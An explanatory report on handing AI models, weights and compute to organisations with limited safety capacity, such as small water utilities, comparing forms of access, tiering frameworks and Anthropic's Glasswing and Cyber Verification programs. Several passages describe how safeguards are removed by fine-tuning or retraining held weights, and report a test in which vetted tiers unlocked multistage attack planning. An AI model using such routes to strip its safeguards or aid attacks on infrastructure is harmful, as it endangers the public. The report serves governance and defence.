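# Staged Transfer of AI Models and Compute to Organisations with Limited Safety Capacity

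## What is transferred, and what safety capacity means

Staged transfer means handing an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the means to run one, to another organisation in steps, with wider access at each step if the earlier ones have gone well. The provider is usually the company that built the system, or a government. The recipient may be a hospital, a public laboratory, a small firm or a poorer state, and is often much less able than the provider to secure and supervise the system.

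Suppose a developer offers a small-town water utility a model that finds flaws in software. The utility runs its pumps and valves through programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, and wants to know which of them an intruder could take over. The model could help the utility find out, but it could also help an intruder. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic's model Claude proved able to help hackers plan attacks on the controllers that water utilities use.

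Offers of roughly this kind exist. On 31 August 2026 the US government launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that brings free cybersecurity and AI tools to under-resourced water systems in Texas. *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (Axios, 2026) listed thirteen participating companies, including Microsoft, Google and the AI developer Reflection AI.

At the least, the utility in the example could receive a list of findings from the developer, who would run the model on the utility's software. Beyond that, it could get a login to the model, a version adapted to its own equipment, a locked machine with the model inside, or a file containing the model itself. The developer might add scanning software, or processors to run it all on. These options differ in how much control the developer keeps and how much work the utility has to do.

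### Weights, compute and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, notes that customising a trained model usually takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a new one.

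Compute is the processing hardware needed to train or use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much is needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 810 gigabytes. One Nvidia H100 processor, which cost about $25,000 at the time, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need eleven processors. Working memory for the longest text the model accepts adds 123 gigabytes and raises the total to twelve processors, or some $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Rounding each weight to one byte cuts the minimum to eight processors and $200,000. The same paper mentions a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, that runs on a personal computer.

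Safeguards are the measures that limit harmful use. Some are built into the weights, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and checks on who may log in. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, illustrates the difference with a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and turn away users who want it for diagnosis. Turning users away is simpler and does less damage to the model, but it works only while users have to go through the developer. A recipient with its own copy of the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing.

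### Five abilities

Safety capacity is a recipient's ability to secure, test, monitor, update and shut down an AI system. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives a good picture of what each of these involves for a utility. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote this guidance with partners from five other countries. It tells operators to establish what capacity they have to maintain AI before they adopt it in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

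*Securing* covers access controls, encryption and the separation of networks, so that the AI system does not give attackers a lasting way into the plant. A recipient that holds the model's weights must also protect them from theft. In *testing*, the operator tries the system first on equipment set aside for the purpose, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the working plant. *Monitoring* starts with an inventory of every AI component and a log of its inputs and outputs. Without these records, an operator may miss drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as conditions move away from those in the training data.

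*Updating* means installing patches and then checking that the model still performs. For *shutting down*, staff need a way to bypass or replace the system and the skill to run the plant by hand. The guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes that skill.

A recipient can be strong in one of these and very weak in another. A rural utility whose operators have turned valves by hand for decades may cope well with a shutdown but have nobody who can read a log. The flaw-finding model also creates work, because somebody has to repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck in cybersecurity is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, because models find so many of them. A utility that cannot patch its flaws is left with a list of them that it also has to keep secure.

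### The forms of transfer

Five forms cover most arrangements. They run from the one that leaves the provider most control to the one that leaves it least.

In *hosted access*, the model stays on the provider's servers and the recipient sends requests through a web page or a programming interface. The provider can see what the recipient asks, set quotas, change the rules and close the account. Shevlane calls this the archetype of controlled access, because the user can use the model but can't copy its files.

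*Hosted fine-tuning* lets the recipient train the model further on its own data, such as a utility's manuals for its controllers, while the model stays on the provider's servers. The provider can vet each proposed change and withdraw the result, so *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) suggests fine-tuning interfaces as a reversible alternative to releasing weights. The provider has slightly less control than with plain hosted access because users have bypassed a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through such an interface, as the NTIA points out.

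With *sealed deployment*, the model runs on the recipient's premises, in hardware or software meant to keep the weights unreadable. Shevlane describes several methods from the research literature. In one, the model performs well only when it receives a secret key, which can sit in trusted hardware. Another makes the model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. An expiring licence gives the provider some power to end use. Attestation, a cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a machine is running, can show that the seal is in place. In 2022, Shevlane called control over software on somebody else's computer "an uphill struggle" and saw no guarantee against a determined attacker recovering the model.

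In *weight transfer*, the provider gives a named recipient a readable copy of the weights. After that, the provider depends on the recipient's word and any contract they have signed. In *open release*, there is no named recipient. The French developer Mistral AI, for example, published its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol whose design, the NTIA notes, prevents any single party from controlling distribution.

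| Form | Can the provider monitor use? | Limit it? | Patch the model? | Revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes, by filters, quotas and rules | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, but tuning can weaken safeguards | Yes, though the tuned version may need redoing | Yes |
| Sealed deployment | Not directly | Partly, by limits built into the software | Only if the recipient installs the update | Partly, by letting a licence or key expire |
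| Weight transfer | No | By contract only | It can send a new version; the old one still works | By contract only |
| Open release | No | By licence terms that are hard to enforce | It can publish a new version; the old one still works | No |

The provider loses the most control in moving from sealed deployment to weight transfer. A provider can end access to a hosted model the same day it decides to. Once the recipient has a readable copy, the provider's power to end the recipient's use, called revocation, is only a legal claim. A provider may therefore set a gate, which is a condition the recipient must meet before it gets more. Anthropic, for instance, required some 150 organisations to meet security requirements before they joined its Project Glasswing.

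Weight transfer and open release differ in risk, though they look alike in most columns of the table. A provider that picks its recipients knows who they are and can refuse careless ones. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) calls restricted downloads an unreliable technical barrier, since people share files and passwords with colleagues, but still considers the restriction worthwhile because it creates some obstacle.

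Tools and compute can go with any of the five. A tool here is software that surrounds a model or works beside it, such as a scanner that feeds a utility's code to the model and sorts the results. On request, Anthropic gives trusted security teams the tools it built for finding flaws, separately from the model it built them for. Hosted access includes compute, because the model runs on the provider's machines. After a weight transfer, the recipient must buy or rent its own compute, though a provider may also supply it as processors or cloud credit. A provider can easily stop credit, but it has little control over a delivered processor, which will run whatever model its owner loads next. Some control over large models remains even after their weights are transferred. The NTIA observes that they are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be legally ordered to take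 them down.

### Where the idea comes from

Staged release entered AI practice in 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied the risks between releases. The pauses gave researchers time, but Shevlane objects that model size is a very crude way to control use, because the smaller versions were worse at almost everything, not just at producing fake news articles.

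Shevlane's own proposal, structured access, responds to a problem with sharing a technology by choosing which parts to disclose. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the final piece of code that produces text. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and could then do everything with it. Shevlane argues that no partial disclosure can give people enough knowledge for the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Structured access therefore lets people use a model at arm's length, with controls on what they may do with it and on their ability to modify or reproduce it. His main example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI ran on its own servers and offered to approved users. He acknowledges that OpenAI did this partly for commercial reasons.

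Solaiman described release options as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes outside audits and research easier but risk harder to control. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) used seven levels, including a separate one for gated download, the nearest equivalent to weight transfer.

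Kembery and colleagues think a single scale suggests that risks and benefits rise evenly from one end to the other for every model and field. They prefer to ask which group gets what kind of access to which part of a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both the gradient and structured access as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead. This description is fair to practice but less fair to Shevlane, who wrote that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets what access.

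The scale also omits whether a weak recipient can use a release, because it ranks releases by what the developer makes available. In 2025, Solaiman and her co-authors distinguished what is available from what people can use in practice, given their money, hardware and skills. A village waterworks could download a free model that needs twelve H100s, but could not run it.

### Why providers transfer at all, and to whom

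A provider may keep more control by only hosting its models, or by not sharing them at all, but the most urgent argument against doing so is that defenders need them. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected many other companies to have models as good as its own at finding flaws within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. On that view, secrecy would gain only a few months, and defenders should be able to use the models during that time. A company's forecast about its rivals deserves some caution, but Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) wrote in October, in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, that other systems, some of them Chinese, were showing similar abilities.

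Research is another reason for transfer. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that unless academics have access to powerful models, no one outside the companies will find out how they fail, and it recommends standard procedures for granting that access. Kembery and colleagues add that if today's models carry little risk and later ones will carry more, withholding access now wastes the safest period for studying them.

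Transfer can also support economic development. People who can fine-tune a model can adapt it to a language or culture that its training data neglected, and a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to the developer. Solaiman fears that without wider access, a few rich companies, mostly Western, will decide how these systems behave everywhere. Shevlane doubts that distributing copies solves this problem, because a copy lets its holder use the technology freely but gives the holder no say in how others use it.

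All of these transfers are partly commercial. Companies sell hosted access, and open release can be a business strategy. Brammer quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicting that the open platform would win. Allied states make transfers to each other partly to protect themselves, because they depend on the same software. Anthropic had partners in more than fifteen countries, and estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack on that partner's code could affect over 100 million people.

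Whether the aim is defence or development, the organisations that need help tend to have little safety capacity, because they lack the money and specialist staff they would need to look after what they receive. About 45,000 US water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, and many of them fall below what security specialists call the cyber poverty line, meaning they lack the funds, staff and expertise for effective security. About 80 per cent of all US water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky connect that weakness to the attacks by Iranian hackers on water systems in twelve states in the summer of 2026.

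Hosted access would spare such a recipient most of the work of securing, monitoring and updating the model, but two pieces of official advice favour running it on the utility's own premises. After the summer attacks, US agencies advised water utilities to disconnect their operational technology from the internet where they could. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models, and ranks network diagrams and equipment configurations among the data most valuable to an attacker. A flaw-finding model needs that kind of data. If the utility ran the model on its own premises, it would have to do most of the provider's work itself. Project Watershed 250 partly addresses this problem by supplying expertise along with the tools for the six months of the pilot.

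## How a provider decides what a recipient should get

Before answering the small-town water utility, a provider has to judge how much damage its flaw-finding model could do in the wrong hands, how badly the utility needs the model, and how well the utility could look after it. The provider can then choose a form of transfer and set the conditions for giving the utility anything more.

In *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ee and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for deciding what a recipient should get when the danger is hacking. Their approach, differential access, is to shape access to AI with advanced cyber skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. In their view, developers usually consider how criminals could misuse a capability but not whether important defenders could safely adopt it. If developers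 withhold a model while attackers get similar tools elsewhere, defenders become easier targets, a problem that Ee and colleagues call an offensive overhang.

The procedure has six steps. The developer rates the model's cyber capabilities, sets a goal, rates and selects recipients, and chooses one of three approaches: promote access, manage access or deny by default. It then works out the organisational policies and finally the technical controls.

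### Rating the model

Ideally, a provider would measure the harm that a release would cause in practice. That depends on how cheaply attackers could adopt the model, how their resources compare with the defenders', and how much damage they could do. Because all of this is hard to estimate, Ee and colleagues use the model's cybersecurity skill as a stand-in, on a scale based on the work of the UK AI Security Institute. Level 0 means no skill. Level 2 matches an apprentice with one to three years of experience, level 3 a practitioner with three to ten, and level 4 an expert. Level 5 matches a moderately resourced nation state, and level 6 a well-resourced one. If a model scores 2 in one area of cybersecurity and 5 in another, the developer should treat it as level 5.

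The score also depends on the software around the model. Ee and colleagues cite researchers who reached 95 per cent on a set of hacking exercises by improving the prompts, tools and supporting code. Earlier attempts had scored 72 per cent or less. A provider that tests the model without such improvements may therefore underestimate its abilities. Recipients and thieves can make similar improvements for a fraction of what it cost to train the model.

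Ee and colleagues let a developer lower a model's rating by adding safeguards. This is reasonable for hosted access, but before a weight transfer it makes more sense to rate the model without its safeguards, since the recipient could remove them.

The kind of skill a model has matters as well as the level. Finding unknown flaws in software helps a software developer more than it helps an infrastructure operator's emergency team. The company that makes the utility's controllers might therefore be a better recipient than the utility, because it could fix a flaw once for all its customers.

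### Rating the recipient

An AI developer's goal determines which recipients are worth considering. Almost anyone in the field could help with a broad goal such as making open-source software safer. The developer would look to the people who write the software and run the platforms they work on if it wanted to catch flaws before release. It would choose security researchers to clean up existing code.

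Ee and colleagues then rate each candidate's criticality, meaning how much others depend on it, and its maturity. Maturity, which is close to safety capacity, covers how well an organisation secures itself and handles incidents, and whether it has the staff and systems to use AI. A developer can check audits, security certificates, past incidents and references from peers.

These ratings produce three classes of defender that deserve priority. Keystone defenders, such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and government cybersecurity agencies, are essential and highly able to adopt AI. Low-maturity critical actors, including many energy and water operators, are also essential but have little ability to adopt AI. Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers and universities, are less critical but have the skills to find flaws that affect everyone. Ee and colleagues would serve keystone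 defenders and low-maturity critical actors first.

That order of priority is hard to reconcile with the entry conditions Ee and colleagues propose. They strongly recommend giving advanced capabilities only to defenders with moderate security, established oversight of AI use, a record of resolving incidents and no major regulatory violations. A water utility that lacks basic cyber hygiene would have first priority for access but would fail several of these conditions and so not qualify, however many people depend on it. Ee and colleagues address this mainly by proposing that firms that protect the utility get the model instead.

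### Three approaches and their gates

The three approaches form a continuum, and a developer may apply different ones to different recipients of the same model.

| Approach | Risk of the capability | Who gets access | Typical form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Open weights or a public interface | Early access and subsidies for firms building security tools for infrastructure |
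| Manage access | Medium | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Tiered hosted access, with weights for selected recipients | Vetted researchers may use functions that filters block for other users |
| Deny by default | Highest | A few defenders, or only the developer and governments | Tightly restricted hosted access, or findings alone | The model's owner tests a defender's systems and reports the weaknesses |

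Ee and colleagues give example tiers for managed access. A keystone defender gets the full model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm can use the model to produce code that proves a flaw is exploitable, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against both.

Ee and colleagues suggest that applicants state what they want the model for and which staff would use it. The developer would then check the applicants' legal status and security practices, and the backgrounds of some staff. Approved users would log in with hardware security keys, and the riskiest models might be available only on secured terminals in controlled buildings. Access could also end when a specific job is finished, for example once a recipient has found and patched the flaws in one piece of software.

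Monitoring is a harder condition to agree on. A developer can spot a stolen account from login times and the volume of requests without reading anything sensitive. To spot misuse by a legitimate user, it may need to read the requests themselves, and a utility's requests could contain the network details the utility most wants to hide. Ee and colleagues suggest encryption that permits some analysis of data without exposing it. They also point out that developers have a commercial reason to monitor less than their competitors.

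A provider can also withdraw access it has already granted. If a model's capability or the risk of misuse rose sharply, force multipliers would probably lose access first, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

### Who should set the tiers

Ee and colleagues write mainly for developers, who would rate their own models and choose their own recipients. Because a developer may then have to decide whether a competitor gets access, Ee and colleagues suggest that a third party could vet the applicants. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain, takes much more of the decision away from developers.

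Tier 1, AI for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download. Tier 2, AI for exploration, is for research and development, and its registration and monitoring requirements tighten as models become more capable. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems. Vetted organisations may use them under a recorded agreement, but they are not available for public download.

Toh and Jain assign a system to a tier on four axes:

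- *Capability* rests on training compute, benchmark results and tests for dangerous skills, with the last of these carrying most weight at the border of Tier 3.
- *Autonomy* runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
- *Domain consequence* is higher in fields such as biological design, defence and the control of critical infrastructure.
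- *Usage and safety* combines the declared purpose with evidence that the system behaves safely, including whether its safeguards survive attempts to train them away.

Each axis gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one applies: T = max(T<sub>capability</sub>, T<sub>autonomy</sub>, T<sub>domain</sub>, T<sub>usage/safety</sub>). This stops a developer from getting a powerful agent into Tier 1 by calling it educational, but it can also be too strict. A small model that only flags odd pump readings would score low on capability and autonomy, but if its maker offered it for operational use in running a waterworks, its declared purpose would put it in Tier 3 with the flaw-finding model. The utility would then face identity checks and logging for a tool that could do little harm.

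None of the four axes measures the recipient. Toh and Jain would give Tier 3 access according to need, responsibility and technical safeguards, but they offer no scale for comparing how careful applicants are. Ee and colleagues do, so a provider could rate the system on the four axes and the applicant on maturity and criticality.

Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign the tiers. Developers can assign them quickly, but without independent verification. Legal thresholds have authority but are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, apply criteria set by an international standards body. Unlike a government choosing trusted partners itself, these evaluators would work from published criteria.

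The case for common criteria is strong. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer's refusal may then achieve little. But independent tiers would need evaluators with enough skill and access, and Toh and Jain admit that the science of evaluation is young. They also accept that some developers will publish regardless, and that restricting the best models concentrates capability in fewer hands.

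### Transfers to states

When the recipient is a state, the provider may have to choose between serving the country from abroad and placing a copy of the model there. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers this choice for a US-led project in which allied governments and companies would jointly train the most advanced models. The project could host the model centrally and give users in every member country access through an API. It could instead transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and host it for local users.

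Central hosting lowers the risk of theft and misuse, but running the model in several countries could be faster and more efficient. Belfield also expects that members may want the weights themselves. He compares the licensed entities to nuclear power stations that receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant under international inspection. Inspectors would check that a licensee had not passed on the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous.

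The comparison with uranium works less well for copying, because an inspector can find that a uranium stock is short, but a copied file leaves the original in place. Belfield would transfer weights only if the information systems were sufficiently secure, and he wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A licensee in a country with fewer specialists would have to achieve better security than the developers had at that time.

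Belfield's project is for the United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. He asks what poorer countries should get, notes that fairness and the danger of misuse on their territory could both justify sharing, and leaves the terms to further research. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) addresses those countries directly. It combines redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology with help in building capacity, and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It makes safety a condition of sharing and sets out what a state needs in order to be ready.

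*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a joint international body that would develop or distribute advanced AI. It warns that lack of access is far from the only obstacle. To be ready, recipients would also need education, infrastructure and local businesses able to use the technology. *Voice and Access in AI* adds the shortage of computing infrastructure, the dominance of English in the data and the uneven distribution of talent. A state that overcame all these barriers could still be refused because it was not trusted. The joint body might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that had joined a governance regime.

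States could also share the resources for AI development or the financial proceeds from AI, rather than access to it. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes sharing access as relatively tractable if somebody governs misuse. Sharing development resources could slow progress at the frontier. Sharing the proceeds would give recipients the most flexibility, but it might do little for a country that wants to help develop AI.

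Revocation is a risk for the recipient. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a European Council on Foreign Relations paper for the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" because a small number of providers can withdraw it. It proposes binding access rights and continuity clauses. A hospital network that has built its work around a hosted model would have good reason to want a continuity clause. The provider would need an exception for emergencies, or it would lose the ability to revoke access, which is the main safety advantage of hosting the model.

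### A worked choice between forms

A simple formula can combine these judgements. For each form of transfer:

Net value = benefit − (probability of loss × harm × share of harm that revocation cannot stop)

Loss here means that the model, or access to it, reaches someone who should not have it. The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Form | Benefit | Probability of loss | Share revocation cannot stop | Net value if harm is 1,000 | Net value if harm is 100 |
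|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 80 | 5% | 0.1 | 75 | 79.5 |
| Sealed deployment | 90 | 3% | 0.7 | 69 | 87.9 |
| Weight transfer | 100 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 90 |

Hosted access has the smallest benefit because the recipient may withhold its most sensitive data, but closing a stolen account would prevent nine-tenths of the harm. The sealed machine is the hardest to steal from, but revoking access would do little once someone had broken the seal. Readable weights have the largest benefit, but revoking access after a theft would prevent none of the harm.

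With harm at 1,000, the expected loss is 5 for hosted access (0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1), 21 for sealed deployment and 100 for weight transfer. The loss from weight transfer cancels its whole benefit. With harm at 100, the losses fall to 0.5, 2.1 and 10, and the ranking of the three options reverses. On these numbers, weight transfer is best when harm is below about 127, sealed deployment is best between about 127 and 625, and hosted access is best above 625.

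The harm that matters is the marginal risk, meaning what the transfer adds to what people can already do with available models. As public models catch up with a provider's model, a leak of that model would add less harm. A provider may therefore hand over an older model while refusing to transfer a new one.

The recipient's safety capacity also affects the result. If a poorly secured recipient had a 30 per cent chance of losing the weights, the net value of transferring them at a harm of 100 would fall from 90 to 70, making transfer the worst choice. A waterworks that could not afford the processors would get no benefit from the weights but would still add risk, for a net value of −10. The risk of withdrawal can also change the ranking. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the provider would end hosted access before the recipient got any benefit from it, and no such risk with the sealed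 machine, the expected benefit of hosting would drop to 72. At a harm of 1,000, its net value would then be 67, slightly less than the sealed machine's 69.

Nobody can yet measure most of these inputs well. Ee and colleagues write that it is difficult to justify or calibrate levels of access without rigorous models of particular threats, so estimates of harm are very uncertain. The probability of loss depends partly on how attackers respond, and they may hack the chosen recipients because those recipients have the model. Benefit is also uncertain, since current tests mostly measure a model's skill at attack rather than its value to a defender.

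The share that revocation cannot stop is clearest for weights. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway. For sealed deployment, the share depends on how long the seal holds against an attacker who has the machine, and 0.7 could be far too high or too low.

The formula also gives refusal a value of zero, which is too high if attackers already have a similar model, because refusing then leaves the recipient exposed. In that case, even a transfer with a net value of zero might be better than refusing. The calculation is most useful for finding how wrong an estimate could be before the choice changes. If the other estimates hold, a provider that is confident the harm is well above 625 can prefer hosting without knowing whether the harm is 2,000 or 3,000.

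### When the neediest recipients fail the test

The main objection to capacity criteria is that they reward organisations that already have money and specialists. Ee and colleagues accept that tiers could widen the gap, and they describe water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities as "target-rich, cyber-poor". The same problem arises between countries. Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI benefit sharing* argues that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, so a very small part of the world's population is likely to get most of the benefit.

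A provider can change the form of transfer instead of refusing a utility with poor security. It could give the model to a security company that monitors hundreds of small organisations, or to the manufacturer of the utility's controllers. For the most dangerous models, Ee and colleagues suggest that their owner run the tests itself and give defenders the results. The utility does not have to guard the model in any of these cases, so its poor security is a much weaker reason to exclude it.

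The weakest recipients may not need the most dangerous capabilities. Ee and colleagues examined five cyber incidents that affected critical infrastructure and judged that misconfiguration was the main problem in each. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel network, the company did not require a second proof of identity for remote access. In the 2020 attacks on Israeli water systems, remote controls were exposed and weakly protected. Five chosen cases can't show how common such errors are, but they suggest that a modest tool for finding bad settings could help a utility a great deal. A provider could promote such a tool widely while keeping the flaw-finding model restricted.

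But a recipient may still be unable or unwilling to use a service. Ee and colleagues warn that a developer might have to charge more than those who most need the service can afford. Realistic testing may also require access to sensitive systems, and if an intelligence agency runs the model, the recipient may fear that the agency will exploit the flaws it finds. Even if the service is free and trustworthy, the utility still has to make the repairs itself.

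Governments could pay for some of the work a recipient must do to pass a gate it has failed. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends grants, training and technical assistance, along with free defensive services like those CISA already runs. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make a similar case for emerging economies in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, arguing that spending on safety and security is a foundation for lasting innovation.

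Changing the form of support answers the objection fairly well for a utility that mainly needs someone to find and help fix flaws in its systems, but less well for a country that wants to build its own AI services. A health ministry that needs a model in a neglected language can't build one from a list of findings. Hosted fine-tuning might give it the model, but the ministry would still depend on a foreign provider to keep it running.

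## How developers widen hosted access in stages

A provider that hosts its model can open it to a few organisations, see what they do with it, and then admit more. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026 with models that find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to about 50 chosen organisations in April and introduced an open application form in October. OpenAI relied more on giving different users different versions of its models.

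### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

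The first group consisted of eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model through Anthropic's own interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they did not need a copy of the weights. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, a review in which the model read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750, which is little for a bank but might be a significant expense for a village waterworks.

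On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. This group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which the first group had not covered well. Anthropic selected organisations by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that in most cases an attack would affect over 100 million people. This criterion favours makers of widely used software over organisations in greater need of help. A small-town water utility would fall far short of it, though the manufacturer of the utility's controllers might meet it.

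In the announcement, Anthropic did not list its security requirements for new members or explain how it would check that they were met. Outsiders could not tell whether the check was a short questionnaire or a full audit, or whether a poorly staffed hospital could have passed.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) of 22 May also reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is the company's own count of discoveries, and it does not show how many were repaired.

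About 200 organisations now had access, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such capabilities. It did not want to release the model generally until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It had not yet built these safeguards and, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. In the meantime, it planned to add more infrastructure operators and enlarge its Cyber Verification Program, which would let many more organisations use the model for specific defensive tasks.

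### Opening up the results, then the model

Anthropic next gave more people the model's results, but not direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model towards harmful ends, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or a security alert.

From 21 August, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could therefore run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside a scanning product called Claude Security. The customer picks code that it owns, and Mythos scans it and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The customer still has to guard the list of flaws, but it never writes a prompt to Mythos, so it can't ask for a working attack. Anthropic's partners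 began to build Mythos into their own security products on the same principle.

Direct access widened on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program. The program had previously offered vetted teams one level of reduced safeguards on less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Security teams need the program because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, though those models still review code and help patch known problems.

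Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules for each tier. In the table below, a red team is a group that tests its own organisation's systems, or a client's, by attacking them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
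| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls the applicant declares | A second proof of identity at login; access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
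| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together.

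These rules fill part of the gap left in June, because anyone can now read which security controls Anthropic expects. Anthropic still relies on applicants to declare that they have these controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already used, so the published list does not show which requirements they had to meet when they joined Glasswing.

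Anthropic tested how much each tier unlocks by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten exercises in planning and carrying out a multistage attack, with five attempts at each. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is nearly the same as the model's 67.6 per cent success rate without safeguards.

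The filters therefore do little to stop most attacks by an approved red team. Anthropic still blocks the most destructive actions, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise relies on choosing the right people and monitoring what they do. The exercises measure only attacks, so they do not show how often Defense Access still blocks legitimate defensive work, which Anthropic admits can happen.

The small-town water utility could apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic thinks suits most infrastructure operators. The entry requirements are much less strict than those in June, but they are tightening. From 15 December 2026, members need a phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived access keys. A utility that cannot meet these requirements could hire a security firm that Anthropic has approved to use Claude on behalf of customers. The firm's staff would operate the model and review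 the results, and the utility would receive only the finished work.

Members must also let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, which may reassure a utility that wants to keep its network details private.

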